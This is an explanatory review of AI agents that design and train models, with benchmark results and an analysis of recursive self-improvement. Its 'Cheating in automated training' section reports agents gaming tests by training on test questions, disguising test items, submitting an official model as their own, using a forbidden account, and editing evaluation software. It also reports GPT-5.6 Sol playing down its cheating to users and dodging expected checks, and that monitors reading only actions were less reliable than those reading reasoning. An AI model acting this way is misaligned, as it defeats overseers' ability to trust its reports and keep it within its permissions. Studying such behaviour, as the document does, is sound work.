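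People also design networks largely by recombining known parts, so recombination alone is a weak objection to machine-designed architectures. StripedMamba, for example, is a human-designed mix of known layers. The evidence of recombination does count against claims that machines have found principles beyond human understanding. The automatic novelty checks can't support those claims either. ASI-ARCH's check compares each proposal with the system's own earlier proposals, so an idea that people published years ago can pass as new.

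A more useful comparison would give human researchers the same computing power and the same starting network, but none of these projects included one. The experiments show that language models can find modest improvements, but not whether they find better ones than people would, or find them more cheaply.

### Whether the gains survive at a larger size

All these systems test designs on small networks as a proxy for larger ones, so they are useful to developers of larger models only if the designs that outperform others at small scale still do so at large scale.

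In ASI-ARCH's results, the gains shrank as the models got larger. One finalist, ContentSharpRouter, had a training loss 0.255 below Gated DeltaNet's at 20 million parameters. At 340 million, with the same amount of text, the difference was 0.054. The designs' ranking also changed. HyenaMAFR had one of the highest test scores at the small size, 40.69%, but was unremarkable at the larger one. OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter went from an ordinary 37.03% at the small size to 44.58% at the larger one, among the best scores there. Some of this change in ranking is noise in the small tests, but such noise misleads an automated search as much as a real change would.

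In the Dublin project, some settings had the opposite effect when the network grew from about 6 million to 22 million parameters and moved to pictures in 100 categories. Mixup, a technique that trains a network on blends of two pictures, had lowered accuracy by 0.68 points before the change but raised it by 0.77 points afterward. The effects of two other settings also reversed. The agent kept its old choices until people told it to retest them. On ImageNet, it kept only two changes from 18 experiments. They raised accuracy by 0.26 points, but the improved network had 20% more parameters, so the gain may not come from a better design.

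Liu, An and colleagues report the most encouraging result. They searched for designs at 150 million parameters. The best one, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second, simpler memory to the one in GDN2. They then trained it at 1.3 billion parameters. They gave every network the same total computing, so a design that needed more computing per token was trained on less text. The new design beat GDN2 in every category they tested, including prediction, common-sense reasoning and finding information in a text.

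This is a stronger test than beating DeltaNet, because GDN2 is a recent design and the matched computing means the new design couldn't win just by using more. But the result covers only one design, tested by its own developers. The computing budget for the larger test was the amount the older Gated DeltaNet used to train on 100 billion tokens. If computing is proportional to parameters times tokens, that is less than a 250th of what Hugging Face used for the main training run of SmolLM3.

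Liu, An and colleagues normally scored each design on prediction, reasoning and retrieval together. When they repeated the search and scored designs only on prediction, the designs it found improved less consistently on the other tests.

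## Agents that train small models from start to finish

Karpathy's autoresearch, which Fortune described, dates from March 2026. It uses the same keep-or-undo rule as Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, but applies it to the whole training program of a small language model.

### Five minutes per experiment

The agent edits the training code and trains the model for five minutes. A fixed test then measures how well the model predicts text outside its training data, and the agent keeps the edit only if the result beats the best so far.

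Karpathy let the agent work on nanochat, his low-cost chat model, for about two days. By his account, it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. He then added those changes to a larger model. The time needed to train that model to the quality of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Some of the changes fixed problems he had overlooked when tuning the code by hand, such as a missing scaling factor in the attention layers.

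The test on a larger model is important because, with 700 attempts, some useless changes could appear to help by chance. If only 1% of them did, about seven would be kept. The speed-up on the larger model suggests most of the gain is real, though a few of the 20 changes may do nothing.

Karpathy wrote the agent's starting program and instructions, and chose the training text, the test, the time limit and the rule for keeping changes. The agent could edit the architecture and the training settings, but not the data or the test. The five-minute time limit favours certain designs, because a change that doubles the work per step halves the number of steps that fit, and a change that helps only late in a long run looks useless.

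Autoresearch shows that an agent can improve a training program that an expert has already written, but not whether an agent could write one itself.

### Starting without any training code

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this harder task. In each run, an agent receives a base model, one test to improve it on, an H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours. It also gets a script that scores the model, but no training code, data or suggested settings. The four base models are Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 billion, SmolLM3 with 3 billion, and Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion. Pairing each model with each of seven tests makes 28 tasks. Several of the leading agents attempted all 28 three times.

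The agent may not train on the test questions, change the evaluation software or fine-tune any model other than the one it received. People choose the goal and the evaluator, and the agent decides everything else, including the data source and the final model. It can consider almost any training method, which gives it more freedom than STAR or DiscoPOP had.

### One run, from 0% to 37.3%

Rank and colleagues published a condensed record of one run, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma 3 for HumanEval, the programming test.

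The agent started by writing a list of seven tasks and checking the clock and the GPU. It tried the base model on 20 of the test's problems, and the model solved none. The agent then searched the web for a public set of programming exercises and wrote a script to train the model on them with LoRA. The script discarded any exercise that defined a function whose name matched one on a list of more than 70 function names from the test.

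The first training run would have taken almost 15 hours to make two passes through 203,178 examples. It hit a time limit after nearly six hours, with 38% of the work done. The agent had less than four hours left, so it cut the training set to 20,000 examples and planned a single pass.

This time the training finished, but the new model did not load. Gemma 3 also processes images, and the evaluation software needed a configuration file that the agent's script had not saved. The agent worked this out from the error message and copied the file from the original model. The trained model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems. The agent had 48 minutes left when it last checked the clock. It trained again on up to 30,000 examples, going through them twice, reached 37.3% and submitted the result.

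The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Opus 4.5 fees, plus up to about $30 for the GPU. The agent lost more than half of that time because it missed the 15-hour estimate, which an experienced engineer would probably have noticed within minutes. It recovered from that mistake and from an obscure software error without help.

According to the record, the agent also measured its progress on problems from the test itself, so its final score may be slightly too high. Warden's separate list of clips for tuning guarded against this.

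### How the scores add up

Rank and colleagues average an agent's results on each test over the four base models, then combine the seven averages. The weight of test i is

w_i = 1 / (official_i − base_i)

and they scale the weights to add up to 1. Here base_i is the base models' average score without any training. The other term, official_i, is the average for the assistants that Alibaba, Hugging Face and Google made from the same base models, known as instruction-tuned models. The table shows the March 2026 results for the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6. The weights follow from the formula.

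| Test | Base models | Base models with examples | Opus 4.6 | Official models | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 22.6% |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9.0% |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 7.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 22.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 9.4% |
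| HealthBench (medical advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 18.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 10.6% |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 | |

Function calling means turning a request into a correctly written command for another program, with the right values filled in.

The formula gives more weight to tests where the official models improved least on the base models. Raising the models from the base score to the official score on any one test therefore adds about 6.2 points to the total, and the seven tests together account for the whole gap between 7.5 and 51.1.

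Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were close behind Opus 4.6, scoring 21.6% and 21.4%. Scores varied by one to two and a half points between repeated runs, so the order of the top three could easily be luck. The change over time is clearer, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scoring 9.9% and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scoring 17.1%.

### How much of the gain is formatting

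The "with examples" column in the table gives the few-shot score, for which Rank and colleagues put a few solved examples into the prompt and did no training. The examples raised the base models' average from 7.5% to 18.1%, a gain of 10.6 points. Opus 4.6 had gained 15.7 points over the untrained models.

A base model often fails these tests because it gives its answer in the wrong form. The base models scored 8.5% on GPQA, where random guessing among the four options would score 25%, because in many cases the software couldn't find a valid answer in what they wrote. Examples in the prompt or a short round of training on almost any tidy set of questions and answers show the model what an answer should look like.

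Function calling accounts for Opus 4.6's entire lead over the few-shot score. Examples in the prompt hardly helped on that test, while training raised the score from 1.5% to 75.9%. The other six tests together contributed about 17.5 points to Opus 4.6's total and 18.0 to the few-shot total, so on those tests ten hours of work by the best agent achieved about as much as adding examples to the prompt.

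The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents. Solved examples can also teach a method, so the few-shot gain may include more than formatting. The few-shot prompts also left out the special markers that separate turns in a chat, which are unfamiliar to base models, while the agents' models had to handle them. But Rank and colleagues expected that agents could reach the 30% range fairly easily, just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought that getting near 50% would probably require distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods.

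The agents rarely tried any of these. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Most agents repeatedly rewrote the same training script with different data and settings. Many also stopped early, and Sonnet 4.5 typically finished within two or three of the ten hours.

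### Beating the official models on one test

In three cases, an agent's model outscored the official version of the same base model. On function calling, the agent's Gemma 3 scored 89% against 67% for Google's version, and the agent's SmolLM3 scored 91% against 84% for Hugging Face's. On GPQA, the agent's Gemma 3 scored 33% against 31% for Google's. GPQA has 448 questions, so a score near 33% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the lead on that test may be due to chance.

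The leads on function calling are too large for that, but Google and the agent had different aims. Google needed a single model that could chat, write, program, refuse dangerous requests and work in many languages. The agent trained a separate model for each test and could let every other ability decline. Epoch AI, a research organisation that charts the public leaderboard on its *PostTrainBench* page, describes the combined score as a measure of broad competence in post-training. The agent may have that broad competence, but each of the 28 models it produces only has to do well on one test.

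### Results after March 2026

In the conference version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scored 27.9%, up from 23.2%. By autumn, several systems had passed 30%. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), researchers from Alibaba and several Beijing institutions compared their system with public leaderboard results and other specialised agents. The table lists some of these results. Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, are programs for running a language model as an agent. Claude Code can also run other companies' models.

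| Agent | Language model | Function calling | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainExplorer | GLM-5.2 | 92.0 | 39.0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4 | 36.2 |
| ANDES | GLM-4.7 | 85.7 | 33.4 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 47.1 | 32.9 |
| Claude Code | Kimi K3 | 9.7 | 32.0 |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.2 | 47.9 | 31.7 |
| AutoTrainess | GPT-5.4 | 96.8 | 26.9 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 23.6 | 19.0 |

AutoTrainess has the best function calling score in the table but finishes well behind Kimi K3, which almost completely failed that test. Function calling has a weight of only 7.5%, so AutoTrainess's 87-point lead there adds just 6.5 points to its total. Its slightly better GPQA score adds another 0.9. Kimi K3's leads on the other five tests add 12.4 points to its total. On creative writing, for example, it scored 36.7% and AutoTrainess scored 4.7%. Function calling is probably the easiest of the seven tests to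 win, because the answers follow a strict format and a program can check them, while learning a format isn't enough to make a model write well.

TrainExplorer tries to fix two habits that hold other agents back. One is staying with the first method that works. The other is changing several things at once, which makes it impossible to tell which change helped. Its process goes as follows:

1. A planning agent searches a library of notes on more than 300 research papers and draws up a list of suitable data sources and training methods for the task.
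2. A second agent picks an earlier experiment and proposes one change to it, either to the data or to the training.
3. A third agent writes the code and starts the run, leaving everything else as it was.
4. A fourth agent compares the new model with the earlier one, both in total score and question by question, and writes down what the change did. The cycle then repeats until the ten hours are over.

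All four agents use GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI. With the same language model, Claude Code scored 7.3 points less than TrainExplorer. TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. In a test on the smallest base model, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning step and 34.2% without the rule of one change at a time. This suggests that both parts help, although the results come from a single base model and some of the differences rest on very few questions. On competition maths, for example, the full system averaged two correct answers out of 30, and the version without planning averaged one third of a correct answer.

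TrainExplorer's lead of 2.8 points over GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much depends on the software around the model, and doesn't mean that GLM-5.2 is the better model for this work. Rank and colleagues had already found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% when run in OpenAI's own software and 7.7% in an open-source alternative. The gap was larger for GLM-4.7, which scored 7.5% in March, the same as the untrained base models, and 33.4% with ANDES, a tool that generates training data to suit the task. The two GLM-4.7 results come from different papers, so other conditions may also have changed, but a gap of 26 points is hard to explain without the tool.

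The best result has improved quickly, from closing 36% of the gap between the base and official models in March to closing 72% with TrainExplorer. The best scores are also now higher than better formatting could plausibly explain. TrainExplorer's models averaged 78.5% on school maths and 59.0% on programming, compared with 45.0% and 31.5% for base models with examples in the prompt. Competition maths remains weak, at 11.4% compared with 29.2% for the official models.

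### Cheating in automated training

An agent that can write any code it likes has many ways to raise a score without improving a model. Rank and colleagues found reward hacking of several kinds:

- Some agents trained directly on the test questions, in one case repeating the whole set ten times so that the model would memorise it.
- Some copied test questions into their data scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. Opus 4.6 once changed the names of the functions while leaving the problems the same.
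- Some studied the questions that their model got wrong and wrote training data to match.
- Kimi K2.5 gave up after several failed attempts and submitted the official model as its own work. A comment in its code admitted this.
- GPT-5.1 Codex Max used an OpenAI account, which was there only to run the evaluation, to generate training data. It had noted early in the run that this was forbidden. Rank and colleagues think that the rule had dropped out of its working context by the time it broke it, some hours later.

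In early trials with simpler instructions, an agent also edited the evaluation software to inflate its score.

To catch such behaviour, Rank and colleagues had a language model audit the code, training scripts and data of each run. Flagged runs received the base model's score. One round of auditing produced 23 flags for contaminated data across five agents. Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in 84 runs, and eight of those concerned HumanEval.

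The penalty does little to deter an agent whose honest attempts have all failed. Such an agent would get roughly the base score anyway, so it loses almost nothing by cheating and gains a lot if the judge misses it. Kimi K2.5 was in that position when it submitted the official model. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can both miss cheating and flag honest work.

It is sometimes hard to tell ordinary practice from training on the test. Engineers routinely look at a model's mistakes and collect data to fix them, and TrainExplorer does the same when it compares results question by question. Writing data for a general weakness, such as misreading dates, is ordinary practice, but writing data for the exact question the model got wrong comes close to training on the test. The distinction would matter much less if the final score came from a separate set of questions.

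Some cases look accidental. The function-calling test is stored online with a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on that section without recognising this, with three of the four base models. The same agent holds the 89% record for Gemma 3 on this test, which should come from a run the judge had cleared, because flagged runs get the base score. In another run, Claude considered using an official model, reread its instructions and went back to the base model.

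The data from Rank and colleagues give only limited support to their suggestion that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The highest-scoring agent also cheated most often, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and was never flagged, while Kimi K2.5, one of the weaker agents, cheated on four different tests.

Evidence from outside the benchmark suggests that cheating is getting harder to detect. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 summarises tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that it did not consider the score a robust measure of the model's ability. OpenAI thinks that training the model to be persistent may have contributed to the cheating, because the model keeps trying when permitted methods fail.

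The British government's AI Security Institute gave the same model machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. The model's reasoning described some of its strategies as cheating, but its summaries for the user often played them down or left them out. In some cases it also took more elaborate steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. In separate cybersecurity tests, however, it attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less than the 15% for GPT-5.5. In the institute's tests of hidden unwanted actions, monitors that could read the model's reasoning remained effective, while those that saw only its actions were much less reliable. A judge that reads only code and data may therefore miss more as the agents improve.

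### Training an agent on records of other agents' work

TrainExplorer and similar systems improve the software around a language model without changing the model. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained the model itself. They had stronger models carry out many small training projects, recorded what those models did, and fine-tuned a smaller model on the records. This is an unusual form of distillation because the student learns how to train other models.

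They first needed projects for the stronger models to work on:

1. A program collected papers from seven research conferences over three years, along with tasks from an existing evaluation platform. An agent checked which of them offered a usable test, which left 547 candidates.
2. Agents located the data for each one, installed the necessary software and confirmed that the test ran. This reduced the number to 315.
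3. Gao and colleagues dropped tests that gave unstable results or could not separate a strong model from a weak one. They kept a test only if GPT-5-mini beat a 4-billion-parameter base model by at least 10 points. That left 281.
4. Stronger models worked on these tasks for up to five hours each, with written advice about common mistakes. One such mistake is failing to teach the new model the token that ends an answer, so that it never stops writing.
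5. Filters removed the records of runs that showed known bad habits, cheated or failed to improve the model. The remaining 324 sessions, cut into 1,240 pieces, became the training data.

The student was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. Its score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.08% to 29.95%. A student with 9 billion parameters improved from 7.72% to 16.46%.

Much of the improvement was in reliability. Before the fine-tuning, the larger student completed at least one training run in 15 of the 28 tasks and beat the base model in 11. Afterwards, it completed at least one run in all 28 and beat the base model in 26. The share of its experiments that improved the score also rose from 25% to 35%. GPT-5.5's share was 21%, though it ran three times as many experiments.

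Gao and colleagues tested the two filters on a shorter version of the benchmark, where 0 means no better than the base model and 100 means as good as the official model. The student scored 30.7 when they filtered records only for bad habits, 26.1 when they filtered only for results, and 53.3 when they used both filters. More than half of the gain from adding the results filter came from function calling, which the shorter version tests on only three base models, so one or two failed runs could account for a good part of the difference.

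The filters also limited what the student could learn. Few of the projects on difficult maths led to a measurable improvement, so the filters removed most of their records, and the student scored zero on competition maths in the short version. DeepSeek's rule of keeping only correct answers favoured easy problems in the same way. The records also contained no examples of an agent using a larger model as a teacher. Gao and colleagues found that the strongest agent in their comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, used a larger model this way in 10 runs, mostly on medical advice and creative writing. The benchmark allows this if the teacher runs on the agent's own machine, and using a teacher may be the quickest way to raise a score on tests that have no simple right answer.

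Gao and colleagues' set-up differed from the official one in several ways. They used version 1.1 of PostTrainBench, which its developers released in July 2026 to make reward hacking harder, but ran it on a less powerful GPU. The students had no web search tool. Instead, the researchers downloaded datasets in advance, including ones that other agents had used in published runs. Earlier agents had therefore already done some of the work of finding good data, which is a large part of the task. All the agents also used the workflow and written guidance from AutoTrainess.

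The student was tested in the same set-up before and after fine-tuning, so its gain of 16.9 points is a fair comparison. Its rank against other agents is less certain. GPT-5.4 scored 26.2% in this set-up and 19.0% in the official results, while GPT-5.5 scored about the same in both. The student's narrow lead over Claude Opus 4.7's official score of 28.6% could therefore be due to differences in test conditions.

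The "RSI" in RSI-Dojo stands for recursive self-improvement. Gao and colleagues say they have not achieved this, because they never used the trained student to build a better version of itself. The largest models the student trained have 4 billion parameters, about a ninth of its own size.

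## Whether building smaller models leads to self-improving AI

In most automated model-building, as in Gao and colleagues' project, a large model helps to make a smaller one, which is usually weaker. Recursive self-improvement requires each new model to be better than its maker at building the next one. Keyword spotters, like the one behind Aizip's talk of "self-evolving AI", do not meet this requirement.

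### The missing successor

If each model built a smaller one, the models would soon be too small to continue. If a model with 35 billion parameters built one a ninth of its size, and each descendant did the same, the third descendant would have about 48 million parameters, far too few to write working training code. Skill at building models would probably decline before then, since RSI-Dojo's student with 9 billion parameters scored little more than half as high on PostTrainBench as its student with 35 billion.

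In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Even if the claim is right, the work improved Luna but not Sol. It could help Sol's successor only indirectly, for instance if the researchers spent the weeks they saved on a larger model.

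People also mean different things by recursive self-improvement. According to a research note from METR (2026), some use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI development that needs no people. By the loosest definition, a model that labels training data for its successor already qualifies. This explains some of the bolder claims. An opinion piece in Common Dreams quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as claiming "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" in 2025, and Jan Leike of Anthropic as announcing this January that the process "has begun".

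The more consequential claim is that AI progress will speed up by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems speed up AI progress while the supply of human labour and computing stays the same. They argue that progress could still slow down with machines doing all the research, if new ideas became harder to find faster than the machines became better at finding them. They were replying to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

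### Findings that carry over to larger models

Developers can try an idea on small models and then use it in a large one. Karpathy's autoresearch did this on a modest scale, where changes found in five-minute runs cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Adding about an eighth more computers would have a similar effect.

An 11% saving in training time is small next to the usual pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. Six successive savings of 11% roughly halve training time, so an automated researcher would have to find one about every six weeks to match that trend. Autoresearch found its first in two days, but it was working on code that still contained an expert's oversights, and there is a limited number of those to find.

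Findings also tend to lose value on the way up. Between 20 and 340 million parameters, one of ASI-ARCH's best designs lost nearly four-fifths of its lead in training loss over a human design. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) has another example. Agents running on Claude worked on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score is the share of a gap that the method closes:

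(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, closing half the gap means reaching 70%. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

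Anthropic's best-known figure also comes from work on a small model. For each new release, the company gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

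Anthropic warns in a footnote that the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, so it should not be read as a gain in real training. Code that wastes 98% of its time can be made 50 times faster, but code that wastes 10% can be made only 11% faster, and engineers have already spent years improving the code that trains the largest models. The test still gives a fair comparison between successive Claude models, and between Claude and a person, on this kind of task.

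### Cheap students and more experiments

Trials on small models also take little computing. If computing is proportional to parameters times tokens, the main training run of SmolLM3 used as much as about 750 of Hugging Face's smallest trials. An agent that sets up such trials and reads the results day and night could test many more ideas before anyone commits to a large run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. The company's supply of computing had also grown, so the agents may be only part of the reason.

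A distilled student could also do some of the research itself. If it wrote training code nearly as well as its teacher with a tenth of the computing, a laboratory could run ten agents on the chips that used to run one. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of computing for running AI researchers among the things that could hold back the feedback, and distillation directly eases that shortage. This is probably the most promising way for small models to contribute, because the student can help without being more capable than its teacher.

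The benefit of running many cheap agents instead of one expensive one depends on the kind of work. Ten cheap agents can try ten learning rates at once, but they won't necessarily choose a better research question than the expensive agent would. If they were trained to copy the same teacher model, all ten will also tend to repeat its bad choices.

### Training a model on its own best work

Developers can also create a successor without a larger teacher. A model often produces better answers when it has extra time or can search through possibilities. Developers can train the model on those answers so that it gives them straight away, then repeat the process with the improved model. Researchers call producing the better answers amplification and training on them distillation.

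The clearest success is AlphaGo Zero, which the Google company DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go. It learned without any human games:

1. For each position, a network gives a probability p to every possible move and a prediction v of who will win.
2. A search program uses these guesses to explore 1,600 continuations. The share of the exploration that each move receives becomes a new probability, π, which is usually a better guide than p.
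3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules of Go decide the winner, z.
4. The network trains to predict both the search's probabilities and the winner, and the improved network guides the next games.

Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

L = (z − v)² − Σ_i π_i ln p_i

The second term is the ordinary distillation loss, with the network's own search as the teacher. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.30 and the search used 1,200 of its 1,600 explorations on that move, the training target for that move becomes 0.75.

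After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network that trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, so search still added a great deal. Each network was better than the last at producing games for the next one to learn from. This closed the successor gap, but only for Go, where the rules determine who won with very little computation.

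DeepSeek used a looser version of the same idea when it trained R1 on the checked answers of an intermediate version. Without a check, training a model on its own answers can make it worse. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly, the majority answer from 25 independent attempts is right 85% of the time, and training on those majority answers would help. On questions where it has only a 40% chance, the majority answer is right 15% of the time, and the same training would make the model more likely to repeat its mistakes.

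Developers designing the next language model can test within hours whether code runs faster. But finding out whether a new training method still helps in a model a hundred times larger may take months and a great deal of money.

### A simple model of growth

A standard model from the economics of innovation shows what it would take for these contributions to add up to an acceleration. Let S stand for the level of AI software, for example how much a model can do with a given amount of computing, and let R stand for research effort:

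dS/dt = S^(1−b) × R^a

The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With a = 0.6, ten times the effort gives about four times the progress. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as S rises.

If people do all the research and their number stays fixed, growth slows down, because the easy ideas go first. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this from industries as different as farming and semiconductors, where steady growth has taken more and more research. If AI systems do the research instead, and R rises in proportion to S, the growth rate becomes

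(dS/dt) / S = S^(a−b)

Each doubling of S takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before, so doublings speed up only if a is greater than b. If b is greater, each doubling takes longer, even though machines do all the work.

The table shows two cases. In both, the first doubling takes 12 months. The last column repeats the second case, except that research effort stops growing once it reaches four times its starting level.

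| Doubling of S | a = 0.6, b = 1 | a = 0.9, b = 0.5 | a = 0.9, b = 0.5, effort capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 15.8 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Third | 20.9 | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| Fourth | 27.6 | 5.2 | 13.3 |
| Fifth | 36.4 | 4.0 | 18.9 |

In the middle column, the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 50 months. Nothing real can grow like that, so some other limit must slow the growth first. The cap in the last column could represent a fixed supply of chips for running experiments. It ends the acceleration after the second doubling, and by the fourth, progress is slower than at the start.

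The assumption that R rises in proportion to S is also generous. If people still have to do part of the work, R might rise only as S^c, with c below 1, and progress would then accelerate only if a × c is greater than b. In the second case, c would have to exceed 0.56. If doubling the level of the software raised research effort by only 40%, c would be 0.49 and the growth rate would fall.

Training time also limits how quickly AI can improve itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in an AI system and the faster research that results. A better training method doesn't improve an AI researcher until someone uses it to train a new one. Even a model as small as SmolLM3 took more than three weeks to train, and an agent that thinks ten times faster still has to wait for the GPUs.

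More money may loosen some of these limits. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* combines two feedback loops. Several research sectors make each other more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. A company that earns more from better models can buy more chips, so the cap can rise. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so the problem of delay remains.

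### How close the feedback is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimated that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 15% per point would multiply productivity by four, while gains of 9% would multiply it by 2.4.

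The feedback looks substantial but too weak to sustain an acceleration on its own. The 9% figure is based on engineers' reports of their own speed, which are poor evidence. Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure has been rising. In the METR note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The acceleration might also stay narrow, with AI systems becoming much better at the measurable parts of AI research, such as lowering a training loss, but not at much else. In PostTrainBench, for example, agents beat Google's own model at function calling by training for that test alone. A self-improvement loop that rewarded only such scores could run fast and produce little that anyone wanted.

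### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence about real AI research comes from the companies doing it. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March, it asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

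Outsiders have been more critical of this sort of survey. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate greatly before it is fully automated.

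When AI speeds up only part of a project, the remaining work limits how much faster the whole project can go, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time, the project would go only five times faster. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

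In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists weaknesses the company acknowledges, including the lack of a standard method and the use of AI to judge AI's work.

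The rise is too large for small errors in the ratings to explain, but it measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast research progresses. Even if a company gave a quarter of its research to AI, the remaining tasks could still limit its overall speed.

OpenAI's figures from the same month show in more detail where people are still needed. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own. More than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

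Outsiders cannot estimate a or b from any of these numbers. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is too thin to forecast where automated research is heading and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report, in particular, how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

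### Two papers that the agents couldn't write

Kirgis and colleagues tested the part of research that benchmarks mostly leave out. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. One question was about the personalities that language models can take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model's input data no longer resembles its training data.

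An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for the language model and further credit for GPUs. The original authors then graded the two resulting papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. They also started with reasonable ideas, close to those the authors had started from, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them when the results were poor. One agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining 110 hours writing a paper to argue that nothing worked. The other planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

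Each agent could ask another AI model to review its draft, but in 15 rounds the reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding qualifications to their claims instead of changing direction.

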